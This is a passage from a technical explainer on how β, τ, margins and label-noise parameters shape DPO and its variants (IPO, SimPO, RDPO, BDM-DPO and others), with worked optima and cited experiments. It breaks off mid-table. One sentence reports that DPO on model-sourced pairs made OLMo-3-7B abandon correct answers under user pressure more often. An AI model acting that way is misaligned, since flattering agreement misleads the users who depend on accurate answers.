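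They demonstrated the problem with a tiny policy that chooses among three responses. The dataset had one comparison for each pair: A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO pushed the probability of A to 100% at every coefficient they tried. They also reported the opposite failure, where a response that never wins a comparison gets a probability of zero. They consider this more common in real data, because many responses appear only once.

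RLHF is less exposed to this problem. Regularization and early stopping keep its reward model's outputs finite, and λ is applied to them only after the reward model is trained. If the trained reward model has a gap of 6, the optimal policy has a Δ of 60 when λ is 0.1 and 6 when λ is 1. DPO has no separate reward model whose training can stop first. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. With one label per pair, there may be no finite solution at which to enforce it.

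Real language models don't fit every pair separately. When a network gives similar pairs the same Δ and annotators split 80–20 on them, the best Δ at β = 0.1 is about 13.9. The best Δ is infinite only if the network can fit the pairs individually. Because training stops after a finite number of steps, β also affects the result by changing the size of each update, separately from its effect on the optimum.

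### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's objective. In their framework, RLHF and DPO both maximize the log-odds of winning a comparison, minus a KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about five times as much as raising it from 60% to 70%. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can dominate the KL term.

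Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of winning instead:

chance of beating a response drawn from the data − τ · KL(π‖π_ref).

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward. IPO's τ is therefore a KL coefficient, like λ, for a reward that always lies between 0 and 1. This leads to a simple loss for each preference pair:

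(Δ − 1/(2τ))².

The target of 1/(2τ) is easiest to derive with two equally common responses, A and B, where A always beats B. Against a random draw from the two, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. Dividing the reward gap of 0.5 by τ gives 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.1, the target is 5, which raises A's probability from 50% to 99.3%. If τ is 1, the target is 0.5, which raises it to only 62%. Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss rises again when Δ goes past the target.

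When annotators disagree, with a share p preferring A, the loss is lowest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

| Share preferring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 20.0 |

When preferences on a pair are split almost evenly, IPO matches DPO if τ is a quarter of β. The two methods diverge as agreement increases, so no single value of τ reproduces DPO across all pairs.

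In the dataset where A beats B and C, and B beats C, IPO's optimal policy stays closer to the reference policy when τ is larger, as a KL-regularized policy should. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives A about 45% when τ is 1 and 96% when τ is 0.1.

Annotator noise affects IPO differently. With a true reward gap of 2 and τ = 0.1, the optimal Δ falls from 3.8 to 2.3 when the noise scale s rises from 1 to 2. IPO has no equivalent of β = λ/s to correct this, because its reward is the preference probability, which includes the noise. IPO avoids infinite targets, but it can't recover what the annotators would have chosen with less noise.

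A finite target can also leave some pairs in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target for the trained policy's log-probability gap is the reference policy's gap plus 1/(2τ). If the reference policy favors the rejected response with a gap of −2, then τ = 0.1 gives a target of 3, which reverses the order. With τ = 0.5, the target is −1, so the loss can reach zero while the model still favors the rejected response, as it should under a strong prior.

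Papers write the IPO parameter in incompatible ways. The loss in Raheja and Pochhi's survey is (βΔ − 1)², so its target is Δ = 1/β. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, print a version in which β also multiplies Δ, so its target is Δ = 1/(2β²). When the parameter is 0.1, the target is 5 in the original loss, 10 in the survey's and 50 in Furuta and colleagues' version.

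### Parameters that describe the labels

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds a parameter for label errors. It assumes that a fraction ε of labels are flipped and uses the loss

−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

With one label per pair, this loss is lowest at Δ = logit(1 − ε)/β. If ε is 0.1, the best Δ is 22 when β is 0.1 and 4.4 when β is 0.5. The optimum is finite even without repeated labels, so β can limit drift again. The two parameters also have separate meanings, since someone could check ε by having experts relabel a sample of pairs, while β depends on how far the developer wants the policy to move.

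Conservative DPO adds to label errors instead of undoing them. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, but a faulty interface flips 10% of the labels at random. 82% of the labels in the dataset then favor A. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can recover the original share as (0.82 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 90%. Conservative DPO mixes in further flips, which lowers the effective share to about 76%.

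| Treatment | Effective share for A | Best Δ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without errors | 90% | 22.0 |
| Ordinary DPO with 10% of labels flipped | 82% | 15.2 |
| Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 | 76% | 11.3 |
| Correcting the share for ε = 0.1 | 90% | 22.0 |

As with β, the choice is how far the target should be from the reference policy. Correcting for noise moves the target further away, which is useful when p is accurate, while smoothing the labels moves it closer, which is useful when the network could otherwise memorize wrong labels.

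With a soft label q in place of 1 − ε, the conservative loss has its optimum at Δ = logit(q)/β. Furuta and colleagues object that this loss also acts on evenly matched pairs. When q is 0.5, it pulls Δ back to zero, although either response would be fine. They propose a geometric version:

−log σ(β(2q − 1)Δ).

In the geometric loss, an evenly matched pair has no effect, and a pair with q = 0.95 has nearly its full effect. For any q above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the optimal Δ is infinite. The soft label changes only the multiplier, which affects the course of training, whereas in the conservative loss it sets a target for Δ.

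Furuta and colleagues compared these losses using PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. A larger version, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of two stronger models on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday planning tasks.

| Method | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 66.2% |
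| Conservative DPO with soft labels | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric DPO | 85.5% | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best on average at predicting which response the labeling model preferred. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the conservative loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action still had a low reward because low-reward actions were common in the training data. The researchers generated text by always taking the most likely next token, which makes the most likely output especially important.

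The formula for the optimum allows another interpretation, because a policy that fits the preferences exactly will still favor a common, low-reward action if β gives the reference policy enough weight. A lower β would move the policy further from the reference without changing the fitted preferences. Comparing the losses at equal distances from the reference policy would help show whether conservative DPO has the wrong form or just had too high a β. The geometric loss did best with a β of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Furuta and colleagues explain that the geometric loss's effective coefficient is smaller than its β because 2q − 1 averages less than 1.

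### Separate coefficients for the two models

DPO multiplies the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference policy by the same β. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, gives each its own coefficient. With G for the trained policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and G_ref for the reference policy's, the loss is

−log σ(βG − β₀G_ref).

Cho writes γ for β₀, but γ is already SimPO's margin here. Setting β₀ = β gives ordinary DPO. For a pair with agreement p, the optimum is

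G = logit(p)/β + (β₀/β) · G_ref.

The ratio β₀/β is therefore an exponent on the reference policy's probabilities. In ordinary DPO and RLHF this exponent is always 1, but a second coefficient lets a developer flatten or sharpen the reference distribution.

Suppose annotators prefer A 70% of the time, the reference policy gives A a log-probability 2 lower than B's, and β is 0.5. Considering only these two responses, the optimal policy produces A 42% of the time when β₀ is 0.5, 84% when β₀ is 0, and 9% when β₀ is 1. If β₀ is 0 and β is 1, the policy produces A 70% of the time, which is the preference matching that Xiao and colleagues wanted.

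Cho adds the coefficient because two reference policies can rank responses identically but differ in how concentrated they are. He argues that only the ranking should matter, so a developer should be able to remove the effect of concentration. Someone who treats the reference policy as a prior could disagree, since a prior's probability ratios are part of the belief it represents.

Cho also analyzes a hinge version, which has zero loss whenever βG is at least β₀G_ref. If training starts from the reference policy and the coefficients are equal, this loss is already zero and the model learns nothing. Ordinary DPO starts with a loss of 0.69, not close to zero as Cho suggests, and the slope of its loss with respect to Δ starts at half the maximum. His analysis of large β₀ is more informative. If β₀ is far above β, pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly start with almost no loss, so training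 mostly widens the gaps on pairs the reference policy already ranks correctly.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

The formula Δ = logit(p)/β also assumes the network can adjust each pair's Δ independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens when it can't. DPO then finds the closest fit among the implicit rewards the network can express, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The result can depend on which pairs the developer collected, even with unlimited labels from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

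Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. θ starts at 0, where all three responses are equally likely, and any change that makes A more likely makes B less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Annotators with s = 1 prefer A over C 73% of the time, and the policy matches this rate when θ = 1/β. With β = 10, the probability of A rises to 37%, while B, the best response, falls from 33% to 30%. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the correct rewards and λ = 10 would move θ to about −0.05, which favors B. DPO would also reach −0.05 if nearly all the comparisons were between A and B.

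Changing β doesn't correct the direction of this error. With β = 1 and the same comparisons between A and C, B falls to 9% and the average reward falls to 0.85. A high β limits how far the policy moves in the wrong direction, but setting β = λ no longer makes DPO equivalent to RLHF, even when s = 1.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that wouldn't affect RLHF's optimal policy, at least when the policy stays close to the reference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

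The improvement doesn't establish that limited capacity caused DPO's poor result, because the extra variables could also help by absorbing mislabeled pairs that the network would otherwise have to fit. Gopalan and colleagues note that a model typically has far more parameters than its dataset has pairs. Such a model may be able to fit every training label, in which case the optimum on those pairs is infinite again and β doesn't limit it.

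## Scales and margins in DPO variants

DPO already contains a margin, which comes from the reference policy. Since Δ is the trained policy's log-probability gap, G, minus the reference policy's, G_ref, the DPO loss equals

−log σ(βG − βG_ref).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with a margin, except that βG replaces the reward gap and βG_ref replaces the margin m. Some variants replace or add to this margin, or cap the gap, while others change the scale β.

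### The reference gap as a margin

Suppose β is 0.1. If the reference policy favors the chosen response by 30, the margin is 3, and the loss falls below its starting value of 0.69 only when the trained policy favors that response by more than 30. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by 30, the margin is −3. A policy that narrows this gap to 10 still favors the rejected response, but its loss is only 0.13.

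If the annotator had picked the other response, both gaps would change sign, so the probabilities of the two possible labels sum to 1. The reference gap can therefore act as a prior, and the optimal policy adds the annotators' evidence, logit(p)/β, to it. Llama 2's margins keep the same sign whichever response the annotator chose, so the chosen response always needs a larger lead to reach the same loss.

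### SimPO's constant margin

SimPO drops the reference policy, and its loss is −log σ(b(a⁺ − a⁻) − γ), where a⁺ and a⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses and b is SimPO's β. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) justifies this by treating the reference policy as uniform. A uniform policy gives every token the same probability, so both responses have the same average log-probability under it. The gap between them is therefore zero, which leaves γ as the only margin.

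The constant γ can't replace a prior because it is the same for every pair of responses. Suppose b is 2 and γ is 1, and the starting model favors the chosen response by 0.5 per token in one pair and the rejected response by 0.5 per token in another. SimPO's losses start at 0.69 and 2.13, so the second pair gets a stronger push in training, with the same target gap as the first. DPO's loss starts at 0.69 for both because it measures each pair's change from the starting model.

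Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a constant a "home advantage". In sports, the home team is known before the match begins, but in SimPO the advantage goes to the response that loses the comparison, as Li and colleagues' version makes explicit, and that response isn't known until the annotator has chosen. With γ = 1.6 and equal average log-probabilities, the formula gives the chosen response a 17% chance of winning, whichever response it is. This is the same missing-probability problem that constant margins cause in reward models. γ also doesn't measure the strength of a preference, since it is the same for every pair.

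SimPO's training objective matches text generation more closely than DPO's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO's reward ranks two responses in the same order as their average likelihood, while DPO's reward often does not. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average likelihood.

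Dropping the reference policy may also reduce factual accuracy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. Accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1% with DPO and to 45.4% with SimPO. They attribute the larger drop to the missing reference policy, but SimPO also averages log-probabilities over response length and adds γ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

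### Converting between the two β scales

For two responses of 300 tokens each, b(a⁺ − a⁻) equals (b/300) · G. SimPO with b = 2 therefore has the same scale as DPO with β = 0.0067, and DPO's usual β of 0.1 corresponds to b = 30.

| Length-averaged coefficient | DPO β for 100 tokens | DPO β for 300 tokens | DPO β for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.002 |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.0025 |
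| 5 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.01 |

SimPO divides β by response length, so at 300 tokens its recommended β of 2 to 2.5 is effectively 12 to 15 times smaller than a DPO β of 0.1, although the raw value is at least twenty times as large. Meng and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At this length, SimPO's effective coefficient is just below that range, so some of its advantage could come from the lower coefficient.

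No single conversion works when the responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 150, b = 2 puts a weight of 0.0067 on each chosen token and 0.0133 on each rejected one. DPO puts the same weight on every token, so longer responses contribute more to its updates. DPO's derivation from RLHF also fails with unequal weights, because Z cancels only if both responses have the same coefficient.

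The recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses β = 5 with a version of DPO that keeps the reference policy but averages log-ratios over tokens. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the optimal Δ is about 17 for 100-token responses, 51 for 300-token responses and 169 for 1,000-token responses. In ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, the optimal Δ is about 8.5 at every length. In the averaged version, β still acts as the strength of a prior at this optimum, but it limits drift from the reference policy per token rather than per response.

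OLMo 3's β would be hard to read as annotator confidence, because many of its preference pairs had no annotator. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that 125,000 of its 260,000 pairs take the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so the label indicates which model wrote the response. They point out that such labels are best explained by a reward equal to the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Under ordinary DPO, the optimal policy would multiply the reference probability by this ratio raised to the power 1/β, so β would set how far to extrapolate from the weak model towards the strong one.

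DPO on these pairs also made OLMo-3-7B abandon correct answers under pressure from the user more often, 32% of the time instead of 12%. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with six other objectives, including IPO and SimPO, and the rate was at least as high each time. Changing the form of the margin didn't prevent the model from learning this difference between the two sources.

### What the SimPO ablations show

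Meng and colleagues removed γ and the length averaging in turn. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Length averaging mattered more than γ. Models trained without length averaging produced long, repetitive text. But removing the averaging also multiplies each token's weight by the response length, unless b is reduced to match, so this row may combine the effects of removing the averaging and increasing the scale.

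γ helped more where its best value was larger. It added 4.7 points for Mistral-Base, where the best value was 1.6, and 1.2 points for Mistral-Instruct, where it was 0.3. The second gain is about as large as the standard deviation that Meng and colleagues report for uncorrected win rates. The Mistral-Base result is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues' own SimPO run scored 17.7% rather than the original 21.5%. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both methods, but they tried twelve combinations of b and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO.

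The ratio γ/b is easier to interpret than either parameter alone. It is the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses at which the loss equals 0.69 and its gradient with respect to the gap is half its maximum size. Training still widens the gap beyond that point, but with a smaller gradient.

| Starting model | b | γ | γ/b, per token | Total gap for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
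| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 240 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 150 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 168 |

Both Base models were trained on preference data from UltraFeedback, but their ratios differ by a factor of 1.6. If γ measured how strongly the annotators felt, it shouldn't depend on which model the developer trains.

Raising γ on Mistral-Base steadily increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, even after win rates had started to fall. It also lowered the average likelihood of the chosen responses. A larger margin can therefore improve the model's ranking of existing responses while worsening the responses it generates.

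Lower drift from the starting model at a higher β is not enough to show that β acts as a prior. Drift fell when β was raised in DPO and when b was raised in SimPO, though it fell more in DPO. SimPO's loss contains no reference policy for b to weight, but with γ fixed, a larger b lowers the target γ/b. Because training starts from the reference model, a lower target can leave the policy closer to where it began. Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low drift partly to a small learning rate.

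A smaller coefficient gave better win rates on Mistral-Base, but on Llama-3-Instruct a coefficient of 10 could outperform the usual settings. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not be worthwhile.

### Margins based on ratings

Amini and colleagues proposed DPO with an offset, which adds a second margin to the reference gap. Its loss is −log σ(βΔ − m), where m increases with the difference between the two responses' scores, at a rate the developer chooses. Amini and colleagues interpret this margin, too, as a threshold. They found that the offset helped most when preference pairs were scarce.

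Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, arrive at the same kind of loss with a different meaning. Their method, RDPO, adds each response's rating to the reward in the RLHF objective. If R is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's, the loss is

−log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁)R).

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β = 0.1 and a rating gap R of two points, the margin is 2 when β₁ is 0.1 and 8 when β₁ is 0.025. The best Δ is logit(p)/β + R/β₁. DPO would give the same Δ if its reference policy had already shifted towards highly rated responses. The margin is therefore part of a prior, and it changes sign when the label contradicts the ratings.

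According to the theory behind RDPO, β₁ should equal β times the average squared error of the rating gaps, divided by a bound on the error of DPO trained on the labels alone. So β₁ should be small when the ratings are accurate and larger when there are many preference pairs. This links β₁ to data quality more directly than any argument for γ does. But the formula requires the true reward gaps, which nobody observes, so Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and reused the best. Doubling every rating and doubling β₁ leaves the loss unchanged, so β₁ indicates how much the ratings are trusted only once their scale is fixed.

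A second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, with variance v. Its loss is

−log σ(βΔ) + (R − βΔ)²/(2v).

This method assumes that rating errors follow a normal distribution and that ratings and labels are independent given the responses. The second assumption fails in the dataset Viano and colleagues used, a version of UltraFeedback in which the chosen response is the one GPT-4 rated highest. The ratings determine the label, so counting both as evidence counts the same judgment twice.

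The labels also have little effect at ML-RDPO's tuned setting. At the optimum, βΔ = R + v · σ(−βΔ), so a label can move βΔ by at most v, which was 0.01. For a two-point rating gap, the best βΔ is 2.001. This makes the loss almost equivalent to that of Distilled DPO, an older method that fits only the ratings. ML-RDPO did better than Distilled DPO on average, but with a learning rate ten times as high.

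Viano and colleagues compared their methods with DPO, IPO, SimPO and others on three models and two chat benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the rest. They then corrupted the ratings by swapping the two responses' scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. Performance fell quickly with β₁ = 0.025 but hardly changed with β₁ = 0.1, as expected if β₁ expresses trust in the ratings. However, swapping 30% of the scores also cuts the average margin by about 60%, so the stable result doesn't show how much the correct ratings contributed at β₁ = 0.1.

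Li and colleagues' margin also varies between pairs, and they describe it as the strength of the preference, but they compute it from the trained model's own probabilities. Before normalization, the margin is 0.7 when both responses have an average token probability of 0.3, and it falls to 0.09 if the chosen response's probability rises to 0.9 while the other's stays at 0.3. The margin therefore shrinks as the model comes to favor the chosen response, whereas ChARM's grows. Li and colleagues' method beat their SimPO scores by 3.2 points in length-corrected win rate on Mistral-Base, but the two were within 0.3 points on the other three models.

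### Changing β by batch or by pair

β-DPO sets β separately for each batch of training pairs. It computes the average implicit reward gap in the batch and raises β when this average is above its recent level. The paper presents the gap as a sign of data quality, but it also depends on the state of the model. Every implicit reward gap is zero at the start of training, whatever the quality of the pairs, and the gaps grow as the model learns. β-DPO also filters out pairs with unusual gaps, so comparing the full method with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of changing β.

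Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO (2025) adjusts β for each preference pair. It estimates how strongly the model would favor the chosen response if β were slightly lower or higher, by changing the balance between the trained and reference models' outputs. If the lower β would separate the responses better, the method lowers β, and if the higher β would, it raises it. The ε is the size of this change, not a label-noise rate. The signal comes entirely from the two models, so it measures model state. Lee and colleagues report better chat-benchmark scores than DPO with a fixed β.

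SP²DPO is the variant closest to the confidence reading, since it raises β when other language models judge that the difference between the responses is large and the label is reliable. Those judgments don't depend on the model being trained. As a useful control, He et al. gave each pair a random β between 0.03 and 0.3. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the three models with this control.

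| How β was set | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned value for all pairs | 7.45% | 41.08% | 34.80% |
| Random for each pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | 32.02% |
| Judged for each pair, default setup | 6.82% | 41.02% | 34.19% |
| Judged for each pair, best setup | 7.55% | 42.15% | 34.19% |

The default setup averages over three judge models and three prompts. It beat random values by 0.8 to 2.2 points but never beat a single tuned β. The method's two wins over tuned DPO, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, came from picking the best combination of judge and prompt by its score on the same benchmark. The judgments seem to help when β varies between pairs, but the results give little reason to vary it. Shuffling the judged values among pairs would be a better control than drawing values at random, since it would preserve their average and spread.

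He and colleagues prove that varying β isn't the same as weighting pairs. A weight leaves a pair's best Δ unchanged, while a higher β lowers it. If votes on similar pairs split 90–10, the best Δ is 7.3 when β is 0.3 and 73 when β is 0.03. SP²DPO gives clear pairs a higher β, so at the optimum it would move the policy less on them for a given split of votes. He and colleagues intend the policy to learn more strongly from clear pairs, but this can happen only during training, while Δ is still small.

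### A margin used as a cap

Huang and colleagues use a margin to stop the gap from growing. Their method, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO), has the loss

−log σ(min(βΔ, M)).

Once βΔ exceeds a cap M, the pair no longer affects training. This cap is M₀ · exp(−kH/H_max), where H is the entropy of the reference policy's prediction for the first token of the response, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and M₀ and k are constants. A more uncertain reference policy therefore gives a lower cap. With M₀ = 3.8 and k = 1, the cap ranges from 3.8 down to 1.4.

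The purpose is to reduce confident errors, which Huang and colleagues define as wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to ten passes through the preference data.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, BDM-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
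| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The largest reduction, 35%, comes after eight passes, when DPO has badly overtrained. Before preference training, the model made 1,615 confident errors, and one pass of DPO raised this only to 1,630. Stopping DPO early would avoid most of the damage that the cap prevents.

The cap's dependence on entropy seems to matter little. On factual questions, the starting model's first-token entropy averaged about 0.9, compared with a maximum of about 10.4. Entropy at that level lowers the cap only from 3.8 to 3.5. In a test on 2,000 questions, DPO made 153 confident errors, the version with a fixed cap made 142, and nine versions with entropy-based caps made between 138 and 143.

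Huang and colleagues use "margin" for two quantities. One is βΔ, which compares two whole responses and is the quantity the cap applies to. The other is the gap between the model's raw scores for its two most likely first tokens. They describe BDM-DPO as holding this gap below 3.8, but the loss doesn't limit it directly. In the test on 2,000 questions, doubling M₀ from 2 to 4 raised the gap by only about 0.04.

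The results for β are also hard to explain by the cap alone. With β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, DPO made 1,701, 1,630 and 1,595 confident errors, while BDM-DPO made 1,599, 1,591 and 1,593. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cap makes the method robust to β. But a cap of 3 on βΔ allows Δ to reach 60 when β is 0.05 and only 15 when β is 0.2, so it doesn't keep the policy at the same distance from the reference as β changes.

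A cap of 3.8 limits the implied probability of a preference to 97.8%. Conservative DPO would set the same target for a unanimous pair if it assumed that 2.2% of labels were wrong, though it would also shrink larger gaps. BDM-DPO bases its limit on the reference policy's uncertainty instead of the labels' error rate, and a model can be uncertain about the first token simply because an answer could begin in many ways.

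## How β changes training: gradient size, learning rate and measured drift

The formula Δ = logit(p)/β describes a run that has reached the minimum of the DPO loss. Before that point, β also affects how fast the policy moves, and a lower β can leave the policy closer to the reference instead of farther from it.

### Two factors in one slope

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ). The factor β scales every update. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy comes to favor the chosen response, and it shrinks sooner when β is larger.

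| Δ | Size of slope at β = 0.1 | Size of slope at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.0040 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.01. By the time Δ reaches 40, the weight at β = 0.1 is less than half the weight at β = 0.01.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so at the first step halving β has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov checked this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The average gradient at the first logged step was 4.1 millionths at β = 0.0005, 8.4 at 0.001 and 16.4 at 0.002. The gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

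SimPO's slope contains the same multiplier. The slope of IPO's loss at Δ = 0 is −1/τ, so lowering τ makes the first update larger, whereas lowering β in DPO makes it smaller.

### Where training stops

Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once the size of its slope falls below a tolerance t. This tolerance stands in for several things that end real training, including noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to t and solving for Δ gives

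Δ = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1).

If β is at most 2t, the slope is below the tolerance from the start, so the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond it, Δ rises to a maximum of about 0.28/t near β = 4.6t, then declines. With t = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, and Δ peaks at about 464 near β = 0.0028. The formula gives 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

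This formula doesn't include the annotators' agreement, p, because it describes training on a single pair with one label. The optimal Δ for that pair is infinite at any β, so only the stopping rule keeps Δ finite.

A peak can also arise without any tolerance. In Kruzhilov's simplified equation for one pair, each SGD step raises Δ by ηg²β · σ(−βΔ), where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly Δ responds to changes in the model's parameters. If g stays constant and training simply ends after N steps, then

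βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = β²ηg²N.

When β is small, Δ is about half of βηg²N, so raising β increases drift. When β is large, the exponential term dominates and raising β reduces drift. Δ is largest when βΔ = 2, at β ≈ 2.9/√(ηg²N). Training for four times as many steps would halve the β at which drift peaks and double the peak Δ. If gradient noise alone set the tolerance, the peak would not move. Repeating a sweep at several training lengths would therefore show which explanation is more accurate.

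### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov varied β from 0.0005 to 0.3 on HelpSteer3, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002 for six passes through the data. Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence from eight sampled responses to each of 256 held-out prompts. At a divergence of 1 per token, the trained model typically gives each token it writes about 2.7 times the probability that the reference policy does.

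The table shows part of the sweep. The second column uses the stopping formula with t = 0.00064, and the fourth is σ(βΔ), the preference probability at the mean Δ.

| β | Predicted Δ | Mean Δ on held-out pairs | σ(β × mean Δ) | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 51% | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 380 | 122 | 56% | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 429 | 152 | 59% | 1.00 |
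| 0.01 | 269 | 75 | 68% | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 171 | 45 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 63 | 22 | 84% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 95% | 0.02 |

Drift peaks between β = 0.0025 and 0.003 and falls on both sides. The models trained at 0.0005 and 0.075 both ended close to the reference policy, although one β is 150 times the other. The model at 0.0005 barely moved because its updates were tiny, while the one at 0.075 moved until the slope of its loss became small.

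The stopping formula matches the general shape of the measurements, but Kruzhilov estimated t from this same sweep and allowed a free vertical scale, so a good fit isn't strong evidence for the formula. The measured means are well below the predictions, which describe the maximum for a single pair rather than an average. The model also drifted at β = 0.001, which is inside the predicted dead zone, and its KL divergence there was higher than at β = 0.02.

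The fourth column tests the prior reading more directly. At the optimum, σ(βΔ) equals the annotators' agreement whatever β is, so every row should show roughly the same percentage. Instead, the percentage rises from 50% to 95%. At the lowest values of β, the runs ended long before the policy had fitted the preferences. From β = 0.01 upward, a higher β does reduce drift, but by less than the optimum implies. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.2 should have cut the mean Δ by a factor of twenty, but it cut it by a factor of five.

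### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A model with Δ = 100 at β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.31, as one with Δ = 50 at β = 0.02, although the first has moved twice as far. A developer therefore can't use validation loss to determine which value of β moved the policy further.

Kruzhilov demonstrated this with pairs of SGD runs that had the same product of β and learning rate, so both runs in a pair began with equal updates. On UltraFeedback, one run used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with 0.0005. The table shows these runs and three similar comparisons after six passes. The last column shows what we would expect at the optimum if rewards were normally distributed, which would make the divergence proportional to 1/β².

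| Dataset and model | β values | Validation losses | KL per token | KL ratio | Ratio if KL ∝ 1/β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
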